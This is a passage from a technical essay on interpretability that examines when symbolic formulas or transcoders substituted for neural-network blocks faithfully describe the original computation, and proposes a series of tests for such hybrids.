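- The formula describes how the block computes those outputs.
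- The formula describes the hybrid.

The formula describes the hybrid's replaced block exactly, because that block now computes the formula. But the original network never contained the formula, and the hybrid's other layers remain hard to interpret, especially after retraining has changed them.

A formula can match a block's outputs without describing its computation. Suppose a block computes the absolute value |x| with two units, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The formula √(x²) gives the same output for every number, but the block never squares anything. If someone switches off the second unit, the block returns 0 for every negative input and still returns the correct value for positive ones, which nobody could have predicted from √(x²) alone.

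To predict what the network will do after an edit, or on very unusual inputs, a researcher needs to know something about the computation.

### What a swap can establish

The argument for substitution is that the later layers have to use the formula's output, so an error in anything they depend on changes the hybrid's behaviour. If an untuned hybrid behaves like the original on a set of inputs, the formula must have preserved most of what the later layers use on those inputs. A correlation between the formula's output and the block's could not establish this.

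The formula also runs without anyone having to interpret it, so a generous reading can't make up for a vague description. Some swaps do fail, as when formulas for one early block of the Qwen model raised perplexity by nearly 2,000 points. Swapping in English descriptions of neurons did about as badly as setting the layer's output to zero.

Replacing a small block also limits how far the surrogate's method can differ from the original's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, but two that hold the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. A formula for one feed-forward layer has to reproduce the network's internal list of numbers at the next step, so it has less room to use a different method than a formula for the whole network.

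A replacement can match a network's final output well without closely matching the output of the block it replaces. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested two replacements for the feed-forward layers of language models. One was a transcoder, a wide layer trained to reproduce the original layer's output with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. The other kept a reduced set of the layer's own neurons and added a trained linear map. The reduced set reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately than the transcoder but kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. The paper concludes that some of what transcoders capture does not affect behaviour. Judging the replacements by predictions alone would therefore favour a different account of the layer than judging them by the layer's own output.

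### Copying an answer without copying the reason

Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, argues that replicating a network's output is not the same as interpreting it, because the copy may rely on different features. In the demonstration, each example has four inputs and belongs to one of two classes. The products x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ are both greater than 1 in one class and both less than 1 in the other. Symbolic regression on the class labels produced a formula that used only x₁x₂, while a neural network trained on the same data used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

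Both rules can classify this data correctly, with a threshold of 1 for the product x₁x₂ and 2 for the sum x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. For example, they disagree when x₁x₂ is 1.5 and x₃x₄ is 0.2, because the product is above its threshold but the sum, 1.7, is below its own. The data contains no such cases, so further tests on similar data would not reveal the difference.

The experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion, though, because Wetzel fitted the formula to the labels rather than to the network's output. The network bases its decision on a score that changes with x₃x₄ even when x₁x₂ stays the same. A formula that closely fit this score would need to include both products. Surrogates for blocks are usually fitted to such continuous values, so they are tested more strictly than Wetzel's formula was. The objection applies most strongly when researchers compare only final decisions, such as the most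 likely next token.

### Matching slopes instead of outputs

Wetzel's alternative is to match the direction of the network's slopes. Suppose the score is f(x) = φ(g(x)), where g is a readable quantity and φ is an unknown invertible function that distorts it. By the chain rule,

∇f = φ′(g) ∇g,

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to each input. Because φ′(g) is a single number, it changes the length of the list but keeps it on the same line. If φ is increasing, dividing each list by its length makes the two equal:

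∇f/‖∇f‖ = ∇g/‖∇g‖

For example, if g = x₁² + 2x₂² and f = g³, then at the point (1, 1) the gradient of g is (2, 4) and the gradient of f is (54, 108). These gradients point in the same direction, so a search that compares directions can find g without first identifying the cube.

Wetzel removes the network's last step, which converts the score into a probability, and computes the slopes at the data points where the network is not almost certain. PySR then searches for a formula whose slopes point the same way. On six problems with a known rule, Wetzel reports finding the exact form in four cases and a good approximation in two. Symbolic regression on the labels recovered three of the six.

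One of the supposed approximations may in fact be the right answer. The rule was

x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1,

and the search returned x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²). Wetzel suggests that the method found a rough series expansion of the division. But a ratio of positive numbers is above 1 exactly when their difference is above 0, so the two formulas describe the same boundary. The labels gave the network no reason to learn the ratio, and the formula with the subtraction may describe the network correctly.

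Wetzel also gives a proof of the reverse, that functions with matching slope directions differ only by some φ. This needs a further condition. Let g = x², and let f be x² for negative x and 2x² for positive x. Their slopes have the same direction everywhere, yet f is not a function of g, because g is 1 at both −1 and 1, while f is 1 at −1 and 2 at 1. A formula could therefore match a network's slope directions without showing that the network treats two regions differently.

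Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, applied the method to neurons inside a network. They trained networks to recognise whether two measurements came from the same moving particle, which encourages a neuron to encode something that stays constant, such as energy. For a particle with energy ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1), where v is velocity and x is position, the search returned

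v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684).

Doubling the true energy gives v² + x² + exp(x + 1.693), so the formula is very nearly twice the true energy.

A formula found this way can't replace a block until someone fits φ separately, because the search discards it. Fitting φ is much easier because it has only one input. The method also doesn't show whether the block works the same way as the formula, which Wetzel acknowledges by calling the interpretation "functional". In the absolute value example, √(x²) and the two-unit block have the same slope everywhere except at zero, where neither has one, so matching slopes would not tell them apart.

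### Substitutes that invent or skip steps

Olah used the same absolute-value function to show how a transcoder can go wrong. The original block returned the absolute value of each entry in a list, using two units per entry. Trained on random lists, the transcoder learned almost exactly those units. Olah then changed the training data so that about 5% of the lists were copies of one list, p, which had 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature that detected p as a whole and wrote p to the output.

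Training rewarded this because one active feature could replace three. The original block has no such feature, and its output can differ from the feature's for inputs close to p. Suppose the feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three positions. For p, the output is (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first entry rises to 1.1, the block returns (1.1, 1, 1), but the feature returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

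A penalty on differences between the transcoder's slopes and those of the block removed the memorised feature, although some of the other features were still slightly off. Olah stresses that these results are preliminary, and warns that a transcoder might satisfy the penalty with features that have steep slopes but are barely active. Symbolic regression could have a similar problem, because it favours short formulas and its average error depends mostly on common inputs.

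*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a substitute that skipped a step. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of all later ones. The researchers built a small network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out each XOR, and the second checks whether both are true. The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs. But it used eight features in the first layer and none in the second, so it had replaced the two steps with a lookup table.

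The training penalty favours such shortcuts, because an active feature can write to more layers with little increase in the penalty. The longer write-up of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Transcoders that each covered a single layer did not show this pattern. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, since nobody knows what steps GPT-2 actually takes.

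In the comments on that write-up, a co-author argued that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different methods. A reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. But even when the outputs always agree, a difference in method can change what happens when someone edits the network. If a researcher blocks the first XOR result in the hand-built network, the second layer can no longer compute the answer, whereas the lookup table has no such step to block.

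### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A substitute may also match the original on familiar inputs but behave differently on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

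The researchers simplified the attention head that does this by keeping only the strongest directions in its queries and keys. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

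Another simplification had the opposite effect. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to the highest-scoring token. This version matched the original on every test except strings with deeper nesting than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

The strongest directions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, which is often enough for familiar strings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example of the same problem. A small network could still identify an easy feature perfectly from only two principal components of its internal representation, but it could only guess at a hard feature with fewer than four. The Qwen surrogates also receive only the directions with the most variance,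 so they may lack information that matters mainly for unusual text.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and, for cases where the original model was right, counted how often the prediction stayed the same. For words that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other programming languages. But they found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting. The gap varies a lot by task, and fitting the simplification to more varied data might reduce it in some cases.

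### Circuit tracing and its error terms

Circuit tracing uses substitutes of this kind to explain large language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders to replace all of a model's feed-forward layers, and called the result a replacement model. The best version for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, after tokens that were very easy to predict had been excluded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still reports agreement of about 50%.

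To explain a single answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model for that prompt. They hold the attention shares and normalisation factors at the values from the original model's run. They also add an error term to each layer's output:

y = ŷ + e

Here y is the real layer's output on this prompt, ŷ is the transcoder's output and e is the difference. The local model then matches the original exactly, and researchers can draw a graph of how features lead from the prompt to the answer.

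The exact match is not evidence for the transcoder, because the error terms supply whatever is missing. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would match, because e would equal the entire original output. A more informative measure is how much of the influence on the answer comes from the prompt through features, and how much comes from error terms. In one example graph, 61% came through features. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a scrambled request for malware, almost everything on the scrambled words was error, so they could not trace why the model refused.

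A formula also has an error term, f(h) − s(h). Adding back the error for a given input would make an untuned hybrid match the original network exactly on that input, however bad the formula was.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that even a perfect fit would not guarantee the same mechanism, so they tested their graphs by intervening on the original model. They also made matching changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers.

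Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such a graph primarily explains the substitute, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful. They discuss a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows a "Texas" feature leading to the answer "Austin". When researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento".

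Šekrst and Geld consider this the best available kind of test, because a wrong graph would probably have predicted an effect that did not occur. But they point out that the features still come from the transcoder, so the test reduces the problem without removing it. That seems right, because a successful test shows that the original model responds to a direction the transcoder found, but not that the rest of the graph is correct.

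They also write that researchers consider a transcoder faithful if its outputs match the original's. Ameisen and colleagues evaluate mechanisms separately, but the criticism does apply to some later work. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 feed-forward blocks it studied in an image generator with transcoders. The new images matched the originals in composition and style but differed in fine detail, and on this basis the paper called the transcoders "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis".

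*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no circuits of a particular kind in a small language model. It ruled out poor transcoders as the cause because the replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. That inference is too strong, because the cross-layer transcoder in the XOR experiment was right on every input but still didn't show one step of the original network's computation.

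### When the formula predicts better than the network

In the Lorenz experiment, the hybrids predicted new paths much better than the original network did. This is good evidence that the formulas describe the Lorenz system better than the network does on those paths. It is also evidence that they describe the network badly there, because the typical errors obey the inequality

‖hybrid − network‖ ≥ ‖network − truth‖ − ‖hybrid − truth‖.

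If the network is typically wrong by 10 and the hybrid by 2, the two must differ by at least 8.

If the network learned a patchwork of rules, as Tan and colleagues suggest, their formulas leave out the behaviour they were meant to explain, because a short polynomial has no separate pieces. The formulas may still be a fair summary of the network on its training path, where both the network and the formulas had small errors.

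Sometimes a formula describes a network accurately even though it is wrong about the world. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues, who trained transformers on the motion of planets. The predictions were accurate, but formulas fitted to them implied different laws of force for different samples instead of Newton's single law. Those formulas are useless as physics, but they show that the transformers had not learned the general law.

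Researchers should compare the formula with the network's outputs, even wrong ones, if they want to explain the network, and with measurements if they want to find a law of nature.

### What the formulas for Llama's arithmetic describe

The odd formulas that Tan and colleagues found for Llama's arithmetic raise the same question. For adding two three-digit numbers, the search chose

x₀ + x₁(1.07 + 1/(x₀ − 70.16) − ε(x₁ + 1/(sin x₁ + 0.80))),

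where ε stands for a very small number. (The published table seems to have lost the first plus sign.) Tan and colleagues present such formulas as approximations of the computation that the model performs.

The researchers gave Llama each problem in words and let it write up to 250 tokens, which often included step-by-step working. A separate program then extracted the final number. The formula fitted to these answers therefore reflects many runs of the whole network, one for each token, as well as any mistakes in extracting the numbers, so nobody can assign it to a particular block.

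Even as a description of the answers, the formula works only within the range of the data. The inputs were all at least 100, so nothing in the search ruled out a formula that divides by zero near 70. For 70 + 50, the formula gives about −190, which is surely not what Llama would answer.

The multiplication formula from the first section, x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)), comes close to dividing by zero when x₀ is the three-digit number 223. Even allowing for rounding in the printed constants, the correction there is at least 120 times x₁, or more than half of the correct product. Llama may have given a very wrong answer to a problem like this, and the search may have fitted the formula to it. Or the sample may have contained no such problems, and the large correction is an accident. Asking Llama to multiply 223 by a few other numbers would show whether the correction reflects the model's behaviour.

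The extra terms also make the formula slightly wrong on almost every problem. For 484 × 726, it gives about 351,219 instead of 351,384. If Llama gets most problems right, as Tan and colleagues infer, then x₀x₁ matches most of its answers exactly and the longer formula matches hardly any. The longer formula can still have a lower average error if it comes closer to a few of Llama's answers that are very wrong. A list of those wrong answers would probably be more useful than either formula.

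Tan and colleagues suggest that counting the ones in a string may have been harder than the other tasks because, in theory, transformers cannot in general count exactly when inputs can be any length. But these strings had only six digits, so there were 64 possible inputs, and the theory does not rule out a transformer getting all of them right.

A correct formula would not reveal the mechanism either. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59. Some features track the approximate size of the result. Others work like a lookup table for the last digits, so that 6 and 9 lead to an answer ending in 5. Later features combine these results. The formula x₀ + x₁ gives the right answer but includes none of these steps. Haiku is a different model from Llama. This account also depends on a transcoder, although intervention experiments support it.

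### How retraining changes the question

An untuned hybrid's score is evidence about the original network, but a retrained hybrid's score is evidence about a new model.

Retraining can also change what the formula's variables mean. Suppose x₁ originally represented the distance between two particles. If the earlier layers change, x₁ might instead represent a combination of distance and speed, and the old interpretation of the formula would be wrong.

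Research on sparse autoencoders points to a similar problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, compares autoencoders trained to reconstruct a model's internal activations with autoencoders trained to preserve its final output. Training for the final output increases the model's loss less, but when this is the only goal, information takes different routes through the model and the features vary between training runs. Retraining a hybrid only on its final loss leaves the surrounding weights similarly free to change, so several retrained hybrids could perform equally well but use the same formula in different ways.

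Whether the formula explains the original network may not matter to someone who plans to use the retrained hybrid instead. The formula exactly describes one part of the hybrid, but a person still has to work out what the formula's inputs mean there and how much the later layers rely on its output.

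## Tests to run on a model with a replaced block

A swap can fail in ways that don't show up in an average score, so judging it takes several tests. The table lists ten, in a sensible order for running them. The first six need no retraining, and a clear failure in one of them may make the last four unnecessary. Researchers should decide beforehand how bad a result must be to count as a failure.

| Test | What it detects | Result that counts against the swap | Status |
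|---|---|---|---|
| Block error on held-out data | A formula that fits only its sample | Much larger error than on the fitting data | Published |
| Agreement with the original on each input | Differences that cancel out in the average loss | Many changed top choices, or a few huge changes in probability | Published, mainly for transcoders and pruned networks |
| Zero, mean, linear and wrong-formula replacements | A formula that adds little | A simpler replacement does as well | Published separately, not together |
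| Inputs unlike the fitting data | Limits on where the formula works | Agreement drops sharply | Published |
| Slopes | Right values with wrong sensitivities | The slopes point in different directions | Proposal |
| Interchange interventions on both models | Agreement that depends on familiar combinations of internal values | The same exchange affects the two models differently | Published for pruned networks |
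| Same extra training for the original | Gains that come from training alone | The retrained original is clearly better | Published for normalisation layers |
| A deliberately poor surrogate | Recovery that owes nothing to the formula | It recovers as well as the real formula | Published for a pruned network |
| Original block put back | Co-adaptation | The restored network does badly | Proposal |
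| Formula fitted again | A change in what the formula has to do | A different formula comes back | Proposal |

### Block error and the harm it does

The first test compares the formula with the block on recordings that were not used to fit the formula. These should come from separate documents or simulations, because neighbouring tokens in one text are too similar for a random split to be a fair test. The block's average output is a useful benchmark, since a formula that predicts no better than this average has captured nothing that varies with the input. Hayes and colleagues used similarly simple benchmarks for attention programs, including an even spread of attention and a randomly chosen token in each row.

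Two formulas with the same block error can do very different amounts of harm. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, gives a formula for estimating the harm. Write δ for the surrogate's output minus the block's, g for the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, and h for the curvature, or how fast the gradient changes. The predicted change in loss is the average over inputs of

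gδ + ½hδ².

Suppose a block has two outputs, A and B, and a formula gets one of them wrong by 0.2. The squared error is 0.04 in every row of this table:

| Error δ | Gradient g | Curvature h | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 in output A | 0 | 0.2 | +0.004 |
| +0.2 in output B | 0.5 | 4 | +0.18 |
| −0.2 in output B | 0.5 | 4 | −0.02 |

An error of +0.2 raises the loss 45 times as much in B as in A. An error of −0.2 in B slightly lowers the loss, but it still makes the hybrid behave differently from the original. Someone who wants to explain the original should therefore replace the loss in the formula with a measure of how far the hybrid's output scores move from the original's. This measure is lowest when δ is zero, so the gradient term is zero and no error counts as an improvement.

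When a block has many outputs, h becomes a table of curvatures, because errors in different outputs interact. If two outputs feed the same later unit in the same way, errors of +0.2 in both reinforce each other, while errors of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel. In a small image classifier, Asiaee found that interaction terms made up most of this table, so adding up separate estimates for each output would be unreliable.

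The formula also assumes small errors, so it would be useless for the layer 1 surrogate in Qwen, which raised the loss by about five nats. Asiaee's bound on the approximation error can grow quickly with the number of layers after the block, so the estimate is probably most reliable for blocks near the end of a network.

The size of a block error can also depend on arbitrary scaling. Multiplying a ReLU unit's output by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 doesn't change what the network computes, but it makes the same relative error in that unit 10,000 times as large when squared. Asiaee rescaled the units of trained networks by random factors between 0.01 and 100 and checked which half of the units two pruning rules would keep. The rule that ranked units by their variance chose sets that overlapped about as much as two random halves would, while the rule that also used the outgoing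 weights kept exactly the same units.

### Agreement with the original on each input

Average loss can stay the same while behaviour changes. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 on one input and 0.2 on another, and the hybrid does the reverse. Their average losses are identical, although their predictions differ on both inputs.

Top-choice agreement is the share of inputs on which both models rank the same token first. Divergence compares all the probabilities:

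D = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the original's probability for a token, q is the hybrid's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Researchers need both measures because a model's top choice can stay the same even when its probabilities change a lot. Asiaee proves that the top choice can't change unless some score moves by at least half the gap between the top two scores. Suppose only two tokens are possible and one scores 3 points higher than the other. If replacing the block lowers the higher score by 1.4 and raises the lower one by 1.4, the same token still wins, but its probability falls from 95% to 55%.

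The two measures can even favour different replacements. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, Asiaee replaced some units either with constants or with linear functions of the remaining units. In one comparison, the linear functions raised top-choice agreement by about 5 percentage points but also raised the divergence by 1.2. (Asiaee measured both under the interchange interventions described below.)

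*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, from May 2026, is a good example of how to report agreement. It gives both measures for Qwen-3 models in which transcoders replace the feed-forward layers:

| Model size | Same top choice | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| 4B | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| 8B | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| 14B | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

These figures come from 50 prompts for each of three tasks, with one position tested per prompt, so 98.7% presumably means 148 matches out of 150 and 97.3% means 146. A gap of two prompts is too small to show that one model's transcoders are better than another's. The tested position always came just after a fixed opening, such as the start of an answer field, and the divergence covers only the 100 highest-scoring tokens. The figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary text, where agreement may be much lower.

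Tan and colleagues report divergence for some of their SLIME formulas, which describe a model's behaviour near one input. For the Qwen hybrids, they assess the effect on behaviour only by perplexity, which doesn't measure how often the hybrids would have chosen a different token than the original model.

Tests should include the median and the worst cases as well as the average. In the particle-tracking network that Soybelman and colleagues replaced with formulas, the hit purity for an event was usually near 100% or near 0%, because the network tended to find a whole track or miss it entirely. With formulas in all three blocks, many more events had a purity in between. So the formulas changed the kind of mistake as well as the number, which the average alone would not show.

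### Comparing the formula with simpler replacements

A formula should do better than four baseline replacements. Setting the block's output to zero shows how much the whole block contributes. Using its average output shows how much of that contribution is constant. A linear map, given the same compressed inputs as the formula, shows whether the formula's nonlinearity matters. A wrong formula, such as one fitted to another block, shows whether any output of roughly the right size would do. The wrong formula's output should match the average and spread of the original block's output, or it will be too easy to beat, as the wrong-category programs for attention heads were.

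Researchers have used each of these comparisons, but none of the language-model studies described earlier tested a single formula against all four. The linear map is probably the most important comparison to add for feed-forward blocks.

The best constant to replace a block with can differ from the block's average output. If the gradients are zero, Asiaee's formula implies that the best constant is an average weighted by curvature. Suppose a block returns 0 for nine tokens and 10 for a tenth, where the curvature is nine times as high. The plain average is 1, but the best constant is 5. A replacement formula could therefore do better than the plain average and still do worse than another constant.

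The choice of comparison can also change which block seems easiest to replace. Suppose formulas for two blocks each raise the loss by 0.2. Setting the first block's output to zero raises the loss by 1.0, and using its average output raises it by 0.25. For the second block, the increases are 0.5 and 0.4. The first block seems easier to replace when the comparison is with zero, because its formula avoids 80% of the increase and the second block's avoids 60%. The order reverses when the comparison is with the average, since the formulas then avoid 20% and 50% of the increase.

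*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar problem in research on circuits, which are small sets of connections that supposedly carry out a task. Researchers score a circuit by replacing the signals on all the other connections and measuring how close the output probabilities stay to the original model's. The study compared pairs of circuits of equal size and counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better score did worse on held-out prompts.

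In one task, GPT-2 has to complete a range of years with an ending later than the start. Researchers made alternative circuits by swapping connections in a previously identified circuit. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs of circuits. When the signals were zeros, it misranked 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate than the other.

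Part of the increase comes from how the study defines a better circuit. Its held-out test also fills the other connections with signals from other prompts, which favours scores that do the same. But even when the score and the test used the same kind of signal, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs among circuits found by four automatic methods, depending on the method. The preferred circuit was only about one or two points worse on average. Zeros sometimes misrank fewer pairs than average signals do. When the researchers compared altered circuits with the established one on a name-prediction task, average signals misranked 33.9% of pairs and zeros only 3.9%.

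Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the unusual inputs that a circuit receives when everything around it changes. They selected 100 misranked pairs and, for 96 of them, found a set of original signals that corrected the ranking when restored, even on new prompts. However, they tried up to 50 sets per pair, and the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute itself.

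The problem should be milder when only one block is replaced, because the rest of the network stays intact. It may return when formulas replace many blocks and receive one another's outputs. A researcher choosing between two formulas for the same block can avoid the problem by comparing each hybrid directly with the original, with nothing else removed. Comparing different blocks takes more care, and a ranking is more convincing if it holds whether the removed block's output is replaced with zeros or with its average.

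### Unfamiliar inputs and slopes

For a formula fitted to encyclopaedia articles, unfamiliar inputs might include computer code, dialogue and text in another language. The test should compare the hybrid with the original network, not with the right answers. Researchers should also count how often the block's inputs leave the range used for fitting. If the models disagree only outside that range, the formula may still be useful within it. If they disagree inside the range, the formula misses something about how the block behaves there.

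The data has to be hard enough to distinguish a good replacement from no replacement. The multiple-choice questions in the attention-head experiment were often too easy for this. In one experiment, Asiaee deliberately made the test data differ from the fitting data by fitting replacements on images from five classes and testing them on all ten.

A researcher can compare the slopes of the block and the formula by changing their input slightly in a random direction and recording how each output changes. Repeating this for many directions avoids computing millions of separate slopes. If the two changes often have different signs, or point in unrelated directions, earlier layers will receive misleading gradients during retraining.

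Researchers have used slopes to fit surrogates, but the studies described here did not use slopes to decide whether a hybrid was ready for retraining. The closest published test is probably that of Ameisen and colleagues, who made matching changes to a language model and its replacement and compared the effects.

### Interchange interventions on both models

An interchange intervention copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. Applying the same intervention to the original model and the hybrid tests both on combinations of internal values that ordinary inputs rarely produce.

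Asiaee ran this test on the digit-reading network after replacing some of the 512 units in its last hidden layer with their average values. Each trial used two images. Every remaining unit had a 50% chance of taking its value from the second image, and Asiaee made the same exchanges in the original and the reduced network. The last column shows how often the two networks then chose the same digit.

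| Units kept | Accuracy on ordinary images | Agreement after exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 98.1% | 95.2% |
| 256 | 98.0% | 78.2% |

Removing another 128 units had almost no effect on accuracy but greatly reduced agreement. The network can probably do without these units on ordinary images because the remaining units contain much of the same information. The exchanges break the connection between the two sets of units and show that the original network was still using the removed ones.

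One proposed test uses the formula to exchange one input at a time. For the force law m₂Δx/r³, a researcher could copy only m₂ into the block's input from a scene where that mass is twice as large. The formula's output would double, and the block's should too. Passing this test would show only that the formula and the block respond alike to more kinds of input. To test the mechanism, the researcher would have to specify what happens inside the block, such as which unit holds 1/r³, and then exchange that value.

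Researchers need to specify such claims in advance. Asiaee cites a 2025 study by Sutter and colleagues, which found that even randomly initialised networks can pass interchange tests if the rule for matching the networks' internal values to an explanation is flexible enough.

Hayes and colleagues also use "interchange interventions" for replacing attention patterns with the output of programs. Their experiment copies no values between runs, so it tests the replacement itself and is not an interchange test in the sense used here.

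### Retraining the original and a poor surrogate

If the model with the replaced block is retrained, the original network should receive the same extra training, with the same data and number of steps. The block that the formula replaced should be frozen in the original network, so that the same weights can change in both models. Any remaining difference in loss is then due to the swap. The GPT-2 experiments on normalisation layers included this control, but nobody reports one for the Lorenz or particle-tracking hybrids.

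The next test is to retrain a hybrid with a deliberately poor surrogate, such as the block's average output or a formula taken from another block. If this hybrid recovers as well as the one with the real formula, the remaining weights could have recovered the performance without that formula. A large gap between the two would mean that the real formula helps the network learn the task. In the Lorenz experiment, a linear surrogate would be a good choice for this test. If retraining brought the linear hybrid's error close to the 12.66 of the retrained hybrid with the real formulas, the nonlinear terms in those formulas would have contributed very little.

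Asiaee's pruning experiment comes close to this test. It removed between a quarter and three-quarters of the hidden units in the last feed-forward layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer that classifies images. The table shows accuracy on 100 classes, where guessing gives 1%. The ranges cover three levels of pruning, and the "before" figures in the first and third rows cover four methods that all did well.

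| Replacement | Before retraining | After ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Averages, with units chosen by their effect on the block's output | 83.2–84.6% | 84.8–85.2% |
| Linear functions of the remaining units | 2.6–4.4% | 84.7–85.2% |
| Randomly chosen units removed | 83.2–84.6% | 84.7–85.3% |

The network performed very poorly with the linear replacement, but after retraining it did as well as the networks with other replacements. Accuracy after retraining is therefore not evidence that a replacement for this layer was good. The original network scored 84.62%, but Asiaee measured this before the ten extra epochs of training, so the table doesn't show that pruning improved the network.

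In this experiment, Asiaee merged the replacements into the network's ordinary weights, so retraining could repair the replacements themselves. With a frozen formula, retraining could only adjust the surrounding layers to compensate. Each setting was also run only once. Even random pruning did little damage at first, so this layer may have been unusually easy to do without.

Recording the loss throughout retraining would be useful, because a good formula might reach a given loss in a tenth of the steps that a poor one needs, even if both end at the same level. That would be a practical advantage, but weak evidence that the formula describes the original block.

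### Putting the original block back

SymTorch's `switch_to_block` command makes it easy to restore the original block after retraining, but none of the studies described here reports using it to measure co-adaptation. Suppose the original network has a loss of 2.40, the untuned hybrid 2.60 and the retrained hybrid 2.45. If the loss with the original block back in place is 2.42, the retrained weights still work well with that block. If it is 2.90, they have adapted to the formula and no longer work well with the block.

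Extra training alone may cause some of the change. To check this, a researcher can again use the retrained original as a control, this time by putting the formula into it. If the formula works much better with weights trained around it than with weights given the same amount of training around the real block, co-adaptation is the likely reason.

A good result with the restored block may also mean that the later layers have learned to bypass it. To check this, the researcher can replace the formula in the retrained hybrid with its average output. If the loss barely changes, the network is bypassing the formula.

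### Fitting the formula again

The last test shows whether the old formula still describes the original block on the inputs that reach the formula after the hybrid is retrained. It involves recording those inputs, feeding them to the original block, and running a new search for a formula on the resulting input-output pairs.

For a block that computes h³, the best straight line on inputs spread evenly between −L and L is 0.6L²h. With inputs between −1 and 1, that is 0.6h. If retraining doubles the range, the best line becomes 2.4h, and if it halves the range, 0.15h. The large change shows that a line was the wrong kind of formula. A search that found h³ on the original range should find it again on either new range.

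Symbolic regression involves chance, so the new formula may differ from the old one even if nothing important has changed. Repeating the search several times on the old recordings shows how much the formula varies by chance. Comparing the formulas' outputs is also better than comparing their written forms, because two very different expressions can give almost the same values over the range that matters.
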